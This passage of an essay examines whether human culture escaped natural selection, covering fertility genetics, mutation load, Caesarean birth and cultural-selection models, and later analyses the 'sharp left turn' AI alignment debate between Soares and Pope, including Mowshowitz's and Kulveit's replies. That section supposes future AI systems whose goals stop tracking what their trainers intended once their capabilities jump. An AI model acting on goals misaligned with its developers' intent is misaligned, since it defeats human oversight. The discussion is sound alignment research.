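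The number of children was itself slightly heritable. Common genetic variants explained 5.6% of the variation among women and 3.3% among men. From these figures we can estimate how fast a trait should change:

*R* = *r* × √*h*² × √*I*.

*R* is the change per generation in standard deviations of the trait's genetic component, *r* is the genetic correlation between the trait and the number of children, and *h*² is the heritability of the number of children. For schooling, Sanjak and colleagues estimate *r* at −0.32 in women and −0.25 in men. If *I* is 0.5, close to the American figure, *R* is −0.053 for women and −0.033 for men. The average is −0.043, since children inherit equally from both parents.

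Icelandic records give a similar answer by a different route. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a polygenic score for schooling and matched it with a genealogy of almost the entire population. For each standard deviation increase in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer, on averages of about 2.8 and 2.7. Half of each parent's effect reaches the next generation, so the expected change in the average score is

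(−0.084 / 2) / 2.84 + (−0.054 / 2) / 2.73 ≈ −0.025

standard deviations per generation. The observed scores of people born since 1940 fell at a similar pace, 0.012 per decade. The researchers excluded older people from that figure because Icelanders with high scores live longer, so the oldest cohorts who survived to give DNA had misleadingly high averages.

The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and Kong and colleagues think the full influence could be falling two to three times as fast. That would still amount to only one or two months of schooling per generation. In the ancient DNA from western Eurasia, the schooling score rose by 0.63 standard deviations over 10,000 years, or about 0.0017 per generation. The Icelandic decline is about fifteen times as fast and in the opposite direction, though the two scores are not identical, so selection on these alleles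 has not stopped.

It is less clear what selection is acting on. The score's effect on family size came almost entirely from births to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger. The effect remained among women with only the minimum schooling, so time spent at university does not explain it. In the British data, schooling was associated with more children, not fewer, once the analysis allowed for age at first birth. Both studies suggest that selection favours early parenthood, and that alleles associated with long schooling are declining because they are also associated with having children later. Stratification may still distort the individual effects in the score, but it can't account for the falling frequency of the alleles themselves.

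The British study included only women over 45 and men over 50, so it could not detect selection through early death, another gap that matters for shielding. Its volunteers are also healthier than the population they came from.

### Small families as a selective event

Natural selection continues when families are small unless everyone has the same number of children, though the fall in fertility is sometimes treated as its end. Contraception has changed which traits matter. When few couples limited births, family size depended largely on age at marriage, health and the ability to conceive. Now it depends more on whether and when people want children. *The Biodemography of Fertility*, a review, reports an argument that psychological and social traits have therefore become more important for selection. An allele that slightly increased people's desire for children might have made little difference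 in 1750, but today that effect could help it spread.

If fertility is partly heritable, low fertility should eventually reverse, even though norms favouring small families can spread regardless of people's genes. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that heritable differences in fertility make a stable world population unlikely in the foreseeable future. By a standard result of population genetics, average fitness grows each generation by a proportion of about *h*² × *I*, where *h*² is the heritability of fitness and *I* is the variance in relative fitness. The British heritabilities average 4.5%, so with an *I* of 0.5, fitness would grow by about 2.2% per generation. A population with 1.6 children per woman would then need about 12 generations, or 330 years, to return to 2.1. If the heritability were 20%, nearer to what some twin studies find, it would take about three generations.

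The slower estimate is easier to defend, but it still assumes too much. It requires the same alleles to favour large families for three centuries, but the circumstances that affect who has children, including how people decide to start a family, keep changing. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) reports that women with only primary education had the most children in every cohort born between 1925 and 1977. Among men, those with more education began to have more children than others only in the cohorts born since the 1950s. Selection on whatever alleles affect men's schooling may therefore have changed direction within a lifetime. Contraceptive pills have been available for only about two generations, so there has been little time to see whether any allele keeps its advantage.

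### Harmful mutations

Shielding people from selection could do harm that takes much longer to appear. Each person is born with about a hundred mutations that neither parent had, and *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* cites an estimate that at least two of them are harmful. The estimate excludes the 45% of the genome that consists mainly of inactive transposable elements, stretches of DNA that once copied themselves from place to place. The other 55% evolves 5.7% more slowly, presumably because selection has removed about that share of its mutations. Multiplying 55% of 6 billion DNA letters by 5.7%, and by 1.1 mutations per 100 million letters, gives 2.1 harmful mutations per person.

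Selection normally removes harmful alleles as fast as mutation adds them. If mutation creates an allele at a rate *u* and each carrier leaves a fraction *s* fewer children, the allele settles at a frequency of about

*q* = *u* / *s*.

A mildly harmful allele is therefore more common than a severe one, and its higher frequency offsets its smaller effect. *The Impact of Population Demography and Selection on the Genetic Architecture of Complex Traits* recounts J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that a population's total loss of fitness, called the mutation load, does not depend on how harmful each mutation is.

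Relaxed selection means that *s* falls, for example because glasses or insulin make a condition less damaging. Alleles then accumulate towards a higher frequency, at a pace that depends on how harmful they used to be. If medicine reduces an allele's harm to fitness from 1% to 0.5%, its frequency will eventually double. But it rises by only 0.5% of its starting value in the first generation, and takes about 139 generations, or 3,700 years, to get halfway to the new level. An allele that used to halve its carriers' number of children and now does no harm would be 50% more common after a single generation. Such alleles are extremely rare to begin with, so even then few people would have one.

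In the best-known projection, *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016), the geneticist Michael Lynch expects people's baseline physical and mental performance to decline by about 1% per generation in populations that can use medicine to offset mildly harmful mutations. Two harmful mutations that each reduce performance by half a per cent would give roughly this figure. He is especially worried about the brain, because mutations in so many genes can affect it.

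"Baseline" is an important qualification, because people who receive treatment need not be any worse off. But each generation would need slightly more treatment, and Lynch expects medical spending to rise as a result. This growing dependence on medicine would be the fourth step of the loop, much as people in the root example came to depend on the root.

The projection's weakest point is its assumption that selection against mild mutations has almost disappeared. Mutations that make people less healthy may also make them less likely to find a partner or have children, so selection through fertility could replace some of what medicine removed. Much selection also happens before birth. According to *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology* (van Oosterhout, Marcu and Immler, 2022), selection against harmful mutations might contribute to the loss of up to nearly 90%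 of fertilised eggs. However, many early losses come from missing or extra chromosomes, so this may do little against the mild mutations that concern Lynch. It is also not well known how much a new human mutation reduces fitness on average. If the reduction were 0.1%, the decline would be 0.2% per generation.

Population history provides evidence that the load of harmful mutations changes slowly. In *The deleterious mutation load is insensitive to recent population history* (2014), Yuval Simons, Guy Sella and colleagues modelled the bottleneck when people left Africa and the rapid growth that followed. Chance has more influence on which alleles survive in a small population, so selection against mildly harmful mutations is weaker. But the team calculated that the average person's load should have hardly changed, and found very similar loads in people of West African and European ancestry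 in two sets of sequenced genes.

This result is reassuring about migrations and population booms, but it does not test Lynch's claim directly. In the models, population size changes while the fitness loss from each mutation stays the same, whereas medicine reduces that loss. The result does suggest that mild alleles respond over hundreds of generations rather than a few. The 1% figure need not contradict this, since it describes a small addition each generation to a large existing load.

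A direct test would compare the number of harmful mutations in people born in successive decades in the same population. *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically* reports that no such study was known, and criticizes most of the literature as editorials with little more than "back-of-the-envelope calculations". Lynch also called for long-term measurements. Without them, relaxed selection is a sound inference from theory, but its size is mostly a guess.

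### Caesarean birth

Medicine sometimes removes only one of two opposing selection pressures, and the other continues. Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues made this argument about childbirth in *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (2016). They assume that larger newborns survive better and that a narrower pelvis has advantages for the mother, so fitness rises steadily as the baby's size increases relative to the birth canal, then drops to zero when the baby no longer fits. Selection keeps the average just short of that point, and some babies are always too large for the birth canal.

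In a simplified model, the mismatch between baby and pelvis follows a bell curve, and the 3% of births with the greatest mismatch are impossible without surgery. The resulting deaths lower the average mismatch by 0.07 standard deviations per generation. For the average to stay stable, fitness must rise by about 8% with each standard deviation of mismatch, up to the point where birth becomes impossible without surgery. If Caesareans save every mother and child, the deaths stop but the 8% advantage remains. The average then rises by 0.04 standard deviations per generation if half of the variation is heritable, and the share of births that need surgery goes from 3% to 3.3% in one generation and 3.6% in two. This agrees with the published prediction that regular use of Caesareans has already raised the rate by 10% to 20%.

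The prediction follows from the assumptions, but critics have good reasons to doubt them. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth, Anna Warrener and colleagues proposed that the mother's metabolism, not the width of her pelvis, limits how large a baby grows before birth. Warrener and colleagues later found that women with wider hips did not use more energy to walk or run. This removes one supposed advantage of a narrow pelvis, but there may be others, such as better support for the organs above it.

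The advantage of being a large newborn has probably shrunk as well, because hospitals that perform Caesareans also save small babies. Sanjak and colleagues cite evidence that selection on birth weight has weakened in industrial societies. If the 8% advantage fell to 2%, the rise would be a quarter as fast.

The prediction is also very hard to check. In the United States, Caesareans went from about 5% of births in 1970 to nearly a third today, mostly because medical practice changed, and a genetic increase of half a percentage point would be undetectable within that trend. Better nutrition can also produce a mismatch, since the baby of a woman who was poorly fed as a child may grow too large for her pelvis. Eva Zaffarini and Mitteroecker reported in 2019 that Caesarean rates are higher in countries where people's height has increased most, which fits the nutritional explanation without requiring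 any genetic change.

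## Cultural selection as a separate selection process

Some customs have spread even though their followers have fewer children than other people. Monastic celibacy is the extreme case. These customs are the evidence for escape by direction. Natural selection on genes can't explain why they spread, but cultural selection might. Cultural selection is the differential spread of socially learned variants, whatever their effect on genetic reproduction. According to Lewens (2024), in *Cultural selection*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman defined it by the rate or probability at which people accept a trait. If a learned habit helps its bearer survive and have children, they counted that effect as natural selection.

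### Learning from people other than parents

An allele that lowers its bearers' inclusive fitness normally disappears, because only relatives can pass on copies of it. A custom can also spread between unrelated people. Children learn it from their parents (vertical transmission), from other adults (oblique transmission) or from people their own age (horizontal transmission). *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) describes the 1981 models in which Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman compared ways of passing customs on. Customs spread slowly when each person teaches one or a few others, and faster when one person teaches many, as when a village priest with no children teaches every child in the parish.

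Boyd and Richerson studied how learners choose among the people and customs around them. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, describes the main learning biases. A learner with a content bias judges the custom itself, for example by comparing two fish traps and keeping the one that looks better. A learner with a context bias judges the person, and copies people who are successful or respected (prestige). A learner with a frequency-dependent bias considers how common the custom is, and often follows the majority.

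In Colleran's account, these biases evolved because they improved genetic fitness. But copying successful people can also spread harmful habits. A boy who copies the best hunter in camp doesn't know whether the man's success comes from his arrows, his early rising or his prayers, so he may copy all three, including any that are harmful. The problem is worse when a harmful habit helps people gain prestige. In Boyd and Richerson's account of small families, people who have fewer children can compete harder for prestigious positions, and those positions bring them more imitators.

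### A costly norm in numbers

Suppose that followers of a norm have 0.8 times the usual number of children, and that all of these children keep the norm. In a stable population, where the usual number just replaces the parents, 100 followers leave 80. If each follower also converts *k* young outsiders, the next generation contains

100 × (0.8 + *k*)

followers. While the norm is rare, it therefore spreads if *k* is more than 0.2. Only the average matters, so it is enough if one follower in 100 is a preacher who converts 25 people and the other 99 convert nobody.

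Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, derived a more general condition. Their costly habit is cooperation, but if people learn from random members of the population, the benefit of cooperation drops out of the result. A rare habit then spreads if

*c* < (*T*₁ − *T*₂) / [*v*(1 − *T*₂)],

where *c* is the cost (0.2 here), *T*₁ is the chance that an outsider who learns from a follower takes up the habit, *T*₂ is the chance that a follower who learns from an outsider drops it, and *v* is the share of children who learn from their parent and not from a random adult.

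| Children who learn from their parent | Chance of dropping the norm | Conversion rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.20 |
| Half | 0% | 0.10 |
| All | 10% | 0.28 |
| Half | 10% | 0.19 |

The threshold falls when fewer children learn from their parents, because followers are at a disadvantage only in having fewer children of their own to teach. If half of all children learn from a random adult, a childless follower is as likely as anyone else to be that adult.

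A norm above the threshold can spread quickly. Suppose each outsider's child learns from one adult and, if that adult follows the norm, adopts it 30% of the time. The norm then grows from 1% to 50% of the population in about 46 generations, or 1,200 years. If the adoption rate is 50%, this takes about 16 generations, or 440 years. Without converts, the norm would fall from 50% to 1% of the population in about 21 generations.

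If a trait's followers have no children, each must be able to win more than one convert for the trait to persist. *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* models a trait that people never have at birth and must acquire from someone who has it. By its equation, if each follower could win 1.25 lasting converts in a lifetime when surrounded by outsiders, the trait would level off at a fifth of the population, because followers would meet fewer people to convert as it spread. This fits religious orders, which can last for centuries as a minority by recruiting novices from other people's families.

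Copying the majority, by contrast, holds back a rare norm and protects a common one. Suppose children start with their parents' norm, then each looks at three others at random and does what most of them do. If half the population follows the costly norm, its share falls to 42% in one generation. If 90% follow it, its share rises to 96%, even without preachers. The tipping point is about two-thirds, so something else, such as prestige, would have to raise the norm to that share. Colleran recommends explaining the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility separately, since each may have a different cause.

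### How a costly norm selects for resistance

Once everyone follows the norm, everyone has 0.8 times the usual number of children. An allele whose carriers all ignored the norm would give them 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many children as other people. This 25% advantage is far greater than any that geneticists have confirmed in ancient DNA, and it would take the allele from 1% to 50% in about 21 generations, or 550 years. If only half the population followed the norm, the allele's advantage over the population average would be 11%. Selection for resisting a norm that reduces fertility therefore gets stronger as more people follow it.

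Real alleles are unlikely to have such a clean effect. If carriers ignored the norm only one time in ten, their advantage would be 2.5%, and the same rise would take about 5,000 years. Few norms last that long, and the next norm that reduces fitness might appeal to different people. Culture could then stay ahead of genes because it changes both quickly and in different directions.

An allele could make people ignore the norm by making them less inclined to learn from others in general. Carriers would then miss useful skills too, and if that reduced their number of children by more than 2.5%, the allele would decline. Selection can thus preserve people's general readiness to copy others even though copying sometimes leads them to adopt harmful customs.

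### Small families as a test case

The founding texts on cultural evolution used the fall in family size as their standard example of culture working against genetic fitness. Selection on family size continues in living people, as the British and Icelandic data show, but this does not explain why small families spread.

Colleran describes two main rival explanations. Many human behavioural ecologists, who study how people balance the costs and benefits of reproduction, point out that education pays in a wage economy, so parents may do better by investing more in fewer children. This would be a genetic advantage only if small families eventually produced more descendants than large ones, and Colleran reports that there is no evidence they do. Many evolutionary psychologists think instead that people evolved to want sex and status and never had to evolve an interest in family size itself, and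 that contraception lets them have sex without children. On this view, fertility could fall without anybody copying a norm.

The case for copying is stronger if people's neighbours affect their family size. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, studied 22 high-fertility communities in Poland. As a community's average education rose, its families became smaller, in a way that neither individual characteristics nor economic modernisation predicted. This is good evidence that social surroundings matter, but it doesn't show whether people copied the educated, the prestigious or the majority. Communities with more schooling may also differ in what children cost to raise.

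### Whether genes or culture leads

Lumsden and Wilson's "leash" is a limit on how far culture can work against the genes that make it possible. The resistance allele imposes such a limit, though it may take 5,000 years to do so.

Waring and Wood give three examples as evidence that genes limit culture. The first is the long period in which stone tools barely changed. The second is the order in which languages acquire colour words (black and white first, then red, then yellow or green), which probably reflects human colour vision. Vision seems to affect only the order, though, not how many colour words a language can have. The third is that early people may have been unable to pronounce "f" and "v" because of how their teeth met. That limit may not have been genetic, since softer food also changes how jaws grow.

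Boyd and Richerson's models allow genes and culture to influence each other, and set no final genetic limit on culture. Useful customs can favour genes for more flexible learning, which in turn allow more customs. The cases of milk and starch support the claim that customs can affect which genes spread, but there is much less evidence that the new genes then changed the customs. The best candidate is brain growth, where the evidence comes mostly from models and comparisons between species.

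Waring and Wood go further and argue that culture now leads. If genes hold culture on a leash, they write, culture is "dragging them straight off the trail". *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint of their 2025 paper in *BioScience*, describes three stages. In the first, genes limit how much culture people can learn, and only here is the leash metaphor accurate. In the second, genes and customs evolve together. In the third, culture solves problems before genes can respond. Waring and Wood think that humans recently entered the third stage and are a long way from completing the transition. They compare it to the change from single cells to multicellular bodies, with organised groups replacing individuals as the main units of selection.

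Waring and Wood's evidence for the third stage includes lactase pills, gluten-free food, wisdom tooth removal and surrogate pregnancy. These examples show culture solving biological problems without genetic change, but they are weaker evidence that culture is replacing genes as a system of inheritance. Their proposed measure also has a flaw. They divide the variation in a trait that culture explains by the variation that culture and genes explain together, and expect the result to approach 1. Suppose that in a country where few children go to school, culture explains 60% of the variation in reading and genes explain 15%. The measure is 0.8. If every child then attends an equally good school, culture might explain 10% and genes 40%, and the measure falls to 0.2, although everyone now depends on culture to read.

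Waring and Wood also predict that selection against people who have no children will weaken in the long run, because skills that benefit the group will matter more than additional births. The norm example suggests a problem with this prediction. A childless engineer may greatly help her city, but this makes her alleles more common only if the people she helps are more likely than others to carry them.

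Competition between groups could still spread customs that harm individuals. Waring and Wood's example is early farming, which worsened people's health and nutrition, yet farming states took over most of the world. But despite their poorer health, the farmers who replaced most of Europe's hunter-gatherers probably left more descendants, so farming is a weak example of escape by direction.

Other researchers doubt that humans are going through such a transition. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, call the questions it raises controversial. The biologist Stephen Stearns thinks the transition may have stalled because migration keeps groups from becoming genetically distinct. Waring and Wood reply that groups can stay culturally distinct while their members' genes mix, as when immigrants adopt the customs of their new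 country. This answers Stearns if culture is already the more important system of inheritance, which is the point in dispute.

### Selection or attraction

All of these views assume that customs compete and that some gain more learners than others. The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that competition explains most of the pattern in culture. He argues that people rarely copy an idea exactly but rebuild it from what they see and hear, and that the rebuilt versions tend to move towards forms that human minds find natural or easy, which he calls attractors.

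Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses an equation by George Price to separate the two processes:

*W* × Δ*Z* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*).

Here *z* is a person's value for some trait, *w* is the number of learners that person influences, *W* is the average of *w*, and Δ*Z* is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right measures selection. It is the covariance between the trait and the number of learners. The second term measures how much learners change what they learn, with each teacher weighted by their number of learners.

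Suppose that half the singers in a village know songs with ten phrases and attract six learners each, while the other half know songs with six phrases and attract four. The average song has eight phrases. Selection favours long songs, so the average would rise to 8.4 if learners copied perfectly. If every learner forgets one phrase, it falls to 7.4 instead. In the equation, the covariance is 2, the second term is −5 and *W*, the average number of learners per singer, is 5, so the average song length changes by (2 − 5)/5 = −0.6.

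Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations and made songs simpler in three ways. In the first simulation, singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, singers with complex songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs look almost identical, so we can't tell from a trend in a custom alone whether selection caused it. This problem rarely arises for genes, because DNA copying is accurate and mutations have no tendency to improve an organism.

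Experiments suggest that changes during copying can have large effects. In a transmission chain, one person learns a story or a rhythm and reproduces it for the next person, and so on. Each person has only one learner, so there is no selection, yet regular grammar and rhythms common in human music emerge within a few rounds. Nettle also cites an experiment in which people chose among computer-generated tunes. Selection acted without copying errors there, and it also produced familiar musical features. Both processes can therefore shape culture, but nobody has measured their relative importance for most real customs.

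The distinction matters for escape by direction. If the second term dominates, people's evolved tastes and habits of thought continually pull customs back towards what used to help their ancestors reproduce. Nettle describes this as a source of resistance to customs that are too outlandish by the standards of past genetic fitness. However, this pull favours genetically useful customs only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones. A taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now helps to spread soft drinks. The first term can also favour customs that reduce genetic fitness, which is how Nettle expresses Boyd and Richerson's explanation of small families. If prestigious people have more imitators and fewer children, selection among teachers spreads behaviour that lowers fertility.

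Lewens thinks the two schools are compatible. In biology, the way an embryo develops makes some variations more likely than others, and selection then acts on those that appear. Attraction could likewise influence which versions of a custom people produce, while selection affects which of them spread.

Lewens's main example is a real counterpart of the poisonous root. The Tukanoan people of Amazonia make poisonous manioc tubers safe to eat through a long process, which includes waiting two days before they cook the bread. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich treats this process as one that generations of selective copying improved, although its users often don't know why it works. Lewens accepts that copying matters but argues that it can't explain how the method began. He thinks people also experimented and learned intelligently, and that a general liking for fermented food could have encouraged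 them to leave the dough standing.

### Whether culture is Darwinian

Some critics object to the word "selection" itself. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson published a list of five misunderstandings about cultural evolution in 2008, and Gabora replied in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution* (2011) that natural selection is the wrong framework for culture. She argues that people constantly change what they have learned before passing it on, that creating new ideas matters more than biases in choosing among them, and that cultural fitness has no objective basis.

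A recent preprint, *Why Culture Isn't Darwinian*, argues that culture doesn't have the problem Darwin had to solve. Changes that an animal acquires during its life mostly die with it, so Darwin had to explain how improvements accumulate anyway. Cultural improvements can be copied directly: once somebody put a handle on one teapot, every teapot could have one. The preprint also distinguishes transmission from inheritance. A child inherits the genes for repairing bone even if they are never active in the parents, but can't learn to ski from parents who never teach it.

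Henrich, Boyd and Richerson give the usual reply in a passage that Lewens quotes. They say that selection occurs whenever heritable variation affects survival or reproduction, and that the variation need not be random. Inventors often have good reasons for trying one kayak design before another, but none of them gets everything right, so competition among the designs still affects which ones spread. The psychologist Donald Campbell went further, arguing that inventors' rules of thumb must have come from earlier blind trial and error. That claim is much harder to support, and the case for cultural selection doesn't need it.

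The example of the costly norm also does not depend on calling culture Darwinian. The threshold of 0.2 comes from counting followers' children and converts, so it would be the same if a founder had designed the norm on purpose, and resistance alleles would still gain 25%.

Nettle's objection about inheritance is more serious for the example, because it concerns whether the counting is possible. An allele passes from parent to child and never back, but two friends who argue about politics for months may each change the other's mind several times, so the number of people each has converted has no clear value. Nettle grants that some cultural traits are passed on almost like genes, such as the sounds of a native language, which children learn early and seldom change. Joining a religious order is also easy to count, since a novice takes vows on a particular day. But a couple's idea of the right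 number of children may come from parents, friends, employers and films, and may change after the first baby, so researchers who want to know how small families spread have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the differences between the Polish communities.

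## What the sharp left turn argument and its rebuttal assume about culture

Contraception serves as evidence in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human history gives us reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI, while Quintin Pope argues that it does not. Their arguments rely on different versions of the idea that human abilities outgrew natural selection.

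### Soares's argument

Soares (2022) makes his case in *A central AI alignment problem*. It has six steps.

1. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It did so through drives such as hunger and sexual pleasure, because apes could not reason about fitness.
3. Human abilities then extended far beyond the ancestral setting. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. (This needs escape by speed.)
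4. Human motives did not come to follow fitness, even once people understood it. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. (This needs escape by direction.)
5. The reasons are general. Accurate thinking helps with almost any goal, so many kinds of training lead towards it, but nothing comparable pulls a mind's goals towards what its trainer wanted.
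6. When an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, its good behaviour will therefore probably not extend with them.

Steven Byrnes's review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, on the difference between abilities and goals. Training tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that happens to fit the training. For example, a forager who was wrong about where the antelope drank went hungry. But one who enjoyed sex and cared nothing for descendants could have as many children as one who wanted them, so selection favoured neither.

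The claim about rockets is true in the sense that Soares needs. Only 43 years, less than two generations, separate the first liquid-fuelled rocket from the first Moon landing. Selection could have continued throughout, as long as it was too slow to adapt people to rocketry. But the Moon landing is weaker evidence about what a single mind can do. Each engineer learned most of rocketry from other people, which is how young hominins had learned older skills for hundreds of thousands of years.

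The claim about condoms combines a claim about motives with one about behaviour. On Soares's account, our ancestors never wanted genetic fitness itself, so the gap between motives and fitness is older than contraception. People's behaviour departed widely from fitness only after culture gave them new means of satisfying the old motives. Only the claim about behaviour therefore requires escape by direction.

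Soares hardly discusses culture. He mentions that some people explain human dominance simply by the invention of culture, and he declines to argue the point.

### Pope's rebuttal

Pope accepts that humans went through a sharp left turn, but thinks that its causes are absent from AI development.

1. In other animals, what an individual learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation.
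2. Brains learn far faster than selection changes genes.
3. Culture let humans pass on part of what they learned, so learning accumulated and abilities grew enormously. (This needs escape by speed.)
4. The architecture of the brain changed very little in the meantime. (This needs escape by speed for the whole of the jump.)
5. Selection did not correct people who learned things that were useless for fitness. (This also needs escape by speed.)
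6. AI developers already spend their computing power mainly on learning itself, so they have no similar reserve to release.
7. The human jump is therefore no evidence that AI will make one.

The fifth claim is true within a lifetime, because selection acts only through births and deaths. Over many generations, the claim fails in some cases, such as dairying.

Pope compares evolution to a developer who designs a learning system, lets it learn for billions of steps, deletes it, and then adjusts the design very slightly. This process loses nearly everything the learners discover, so progress jumps once they can pass some of it on to their successors. No sensible developer would work this way. Pope imagines a carmaker that fits landmines as hubcaps, and argues that when its cars explode, other carmakers learn nothing about their own.

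He also denies that contraception shows how a trained system behaves in new circumstances. A modern couple learned about the world in a city from childhood, rather than growing up in Pleistocene Africa and then moving there. On this view, ancestral and modern humans resemble two AIs with the same design and different training data, so their different behavior is unsurprising. Pope describes human values as almost totally misaligned with genetic fitness. This grants Soares escape by direction, although Pope's own argument doesn't need it.

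Neither the sharp left turn argument nor its rebuttal relies on the idea that culture escaped natural selection by shielding people from it. Caesareans and insulin could weaken selection without making a sharp left turn in AI any more or less likely.

### Whether the human jump counts as evidence

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to Pope's conclusion. He argued that if a company that fitted landmines as hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, that would be evidence about how far to trust carmakers. He also imagined a history in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. People in that world would surely expect AI to develop more smoothly, he reasoned, so our actual history must be some evidence about how AI will develop.

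Pope answered in the discussion below the post, partly in terms of probability. Suppose that some general feature of learning processes causes sharp left turns, and that it made the human jump certain. Let *q* be the chance that the jump would have happened anyway, for reasons peculiar to human evolution. Someone who thought beforehand that the general feature had a 20% chance of existing should, after seeing the jump, put it at

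0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*).

In the view Pope opposes, as he describes it, *q* is close to zero, and at *q* = 0.01 the 20% rises to 96%. Pope thinks *q* is close to 1 because culture released about a billion times more learning than evolution had been using. With *q* that high, the 20% barely changes. At *q* = 0.5, it rises to 33%.

Mowshowitz accepted that if a jump was bound to happen, it would be poor evidence, and people should then discuss the mechanism behind it. He doubted that the mechanism would have seemed obvious to anyone who didn't already know the outcome. Pope thought the gradual world Mowshowitz had imagined was nearly impossible.

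I think Pope is right about the form of the argument, since the human jump supports a general cause only to the extent that it was unlikely without one. But his value of *q* depends on a particular explanation of human history that is much less certain than his argument requires.

### Kulveit's doubts about the cause

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the explanation. Pope's first claim, that other animals pass on nothing but genes, is false. Animals teach and imitate. They also affect their offspring through hormones in the womb, the microbes they pass on, and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons are active both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. Kulveit infers that primates had plenty of capacity for imitation long before humans. If passing on more learning were so valuable,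 it is strange that animals that already had the means didn't do it.

Pope replied that the other channels already carry as much as they can. Each gives the next generation a fixed advantage, whereas human culture passes on more and more. Kulveit answered that animals may pass on little because learning more would not benefit them, rather than because they lack the capacity. The homing pigeons described earlier fit Kulveit's account better, since their routes cannot improve beyond a straight line even if the birds could copy far more. However, neurons that respond when a monkey watches an action do not show how much a young monkey can learn by watching.

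Kulveit prefers to describe culture as a second evolutionary search, which runs on many brains at once and faster than the genetic one. It found fire, language and trade, each of which opened up new resources. Starting such a search might have required something very specific. He imagines a world in which reciting one exact string of 128 bits gives an ancestor 50% more offspring. Animals there could be fully able to copy one another and gain nothing from it until one of them stumbled on the string. A history like that would make sudden jumps more plausible in general, even if AI developers waste very little computing power.

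Humans have also evolved genetically under culture for some ten thousand generations, which makes it hard to tell what first made culture take off. Children today learn from adults much better than young chimpanzees do, but selection may have produced that difference after culture took off. Kulveit compares treating it as the original cause to explaining the origin of chihuahuas by unusual loyalty in their wolf ancestors.

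Pope later said that his explanation required wasted learning to be a necessary condition for the jump, possibly among others. This claim is easier to defend but less useful for prediction, because if the jump also required crossing a threshold, we would need to know whether AI has one. The cultural brain model of Muthukrishna and colleagues has such a threshold, since its simulations produce runaway growth only when copying is faithful enough. In such a system, a small, gradual improvement in individual learners can start a sudden change in the whole population.

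### The jump by period

Whether the brain changed "very little" depends on when the jump happened. The table divides the past at the origin of *Homo sapiens*, the start of farming and the start of industry, using the generation counts from the first section.

| Period | Gain in capability | Generations available | Evidence of genetic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before *Homo sapiens* (3.3 million to 300,000 years ago) | Flaked stones, handaxes, fire-making | About 118,000 | Strong: brains roughly tripled in size, though the part culture played is disputed |
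| *Homo sapiens* before farming | Fish hooks, more varied tools, settlement of most of the world | About 11,500 | Likely but poorly dated: smaller faces and teeth, changes in genes for processing fats |
| Farming to industry | Crops, herds, cities, writing, early science | About 420 | Clear for digestion and immunity, uncertain for behaviour |
| Since industry | Engines, vaccines, aircraft, computers | About 9 | Small, with alleles linked to schooling becoming rarer in recent Icelandic cohorts |

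Genes can't explain the last row. In Iceland the polygenic score for schooling has been falling by about 0.025 standard deviations per generation, so nine generations at that rate would change it by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and in the wrong direction. The claims about rockets and brain architecture both hold for this period.

Soares cites airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity to show that our species broke sharply with the rest of nature, and these measures also rose in this period. Nobody flew until the first balloons in 1783. If a newly evolved kind of mind had been enough, people should have surpassed other animals on these measures long before that, so the delay favours the cultural explanation. But chimpanzees raised among people do not learn engineering, so our genes must supply a capacity that theirs do not.

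Selection was active between farming and industry and may have affected minds as well as bodies, but this does little to weaken Pope's claim about the brain. Farming began separately in south-west Asia and the Andes, among peoples whose ancestors had separated tens of thousands of years earlier, and Aboriginal Australians learn English easily. The simplest explanation is that the general capacity for learning a complex culture already existed when the ancestors of today's non-Africans left Africa, about 2,000 generations ago. Separate populations could have evolved the same capacity in parallel, but no evidence requires this. Pope's claim is therefore well supported for the past 54,000 years, provided that "architecture" means this general capacity and the claim allows for smaller changes in temperament or ability.

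About 10,000 generations lie between the first *Homo sapiens* and that departure. Brains were already close to their present size, but skulls preserve little about their internal organisation, and no *Homo sapiens* genomes survive from most of the period. Selection could have kept improving people's ability to learn from one another. If it did, genes and culture together built up the human capacity for learning, and part of the reserve that culture later released did not exist when culture began to accumulate.

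The claim that the brain barely changed is wrong for the period before *Homo sapiens*, though tools also changed too slowly then to count as a jump. Pope can still say that individual brains improved gradually and that culture caused the sudden jump. The biology supports him on timing, since the jump came long after the last large growth of the brain. But it does not show what started cumulative culture, and his estimate that the jump was bound to happen depends on knowing that.

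### Whether humans still serve genetic fitness

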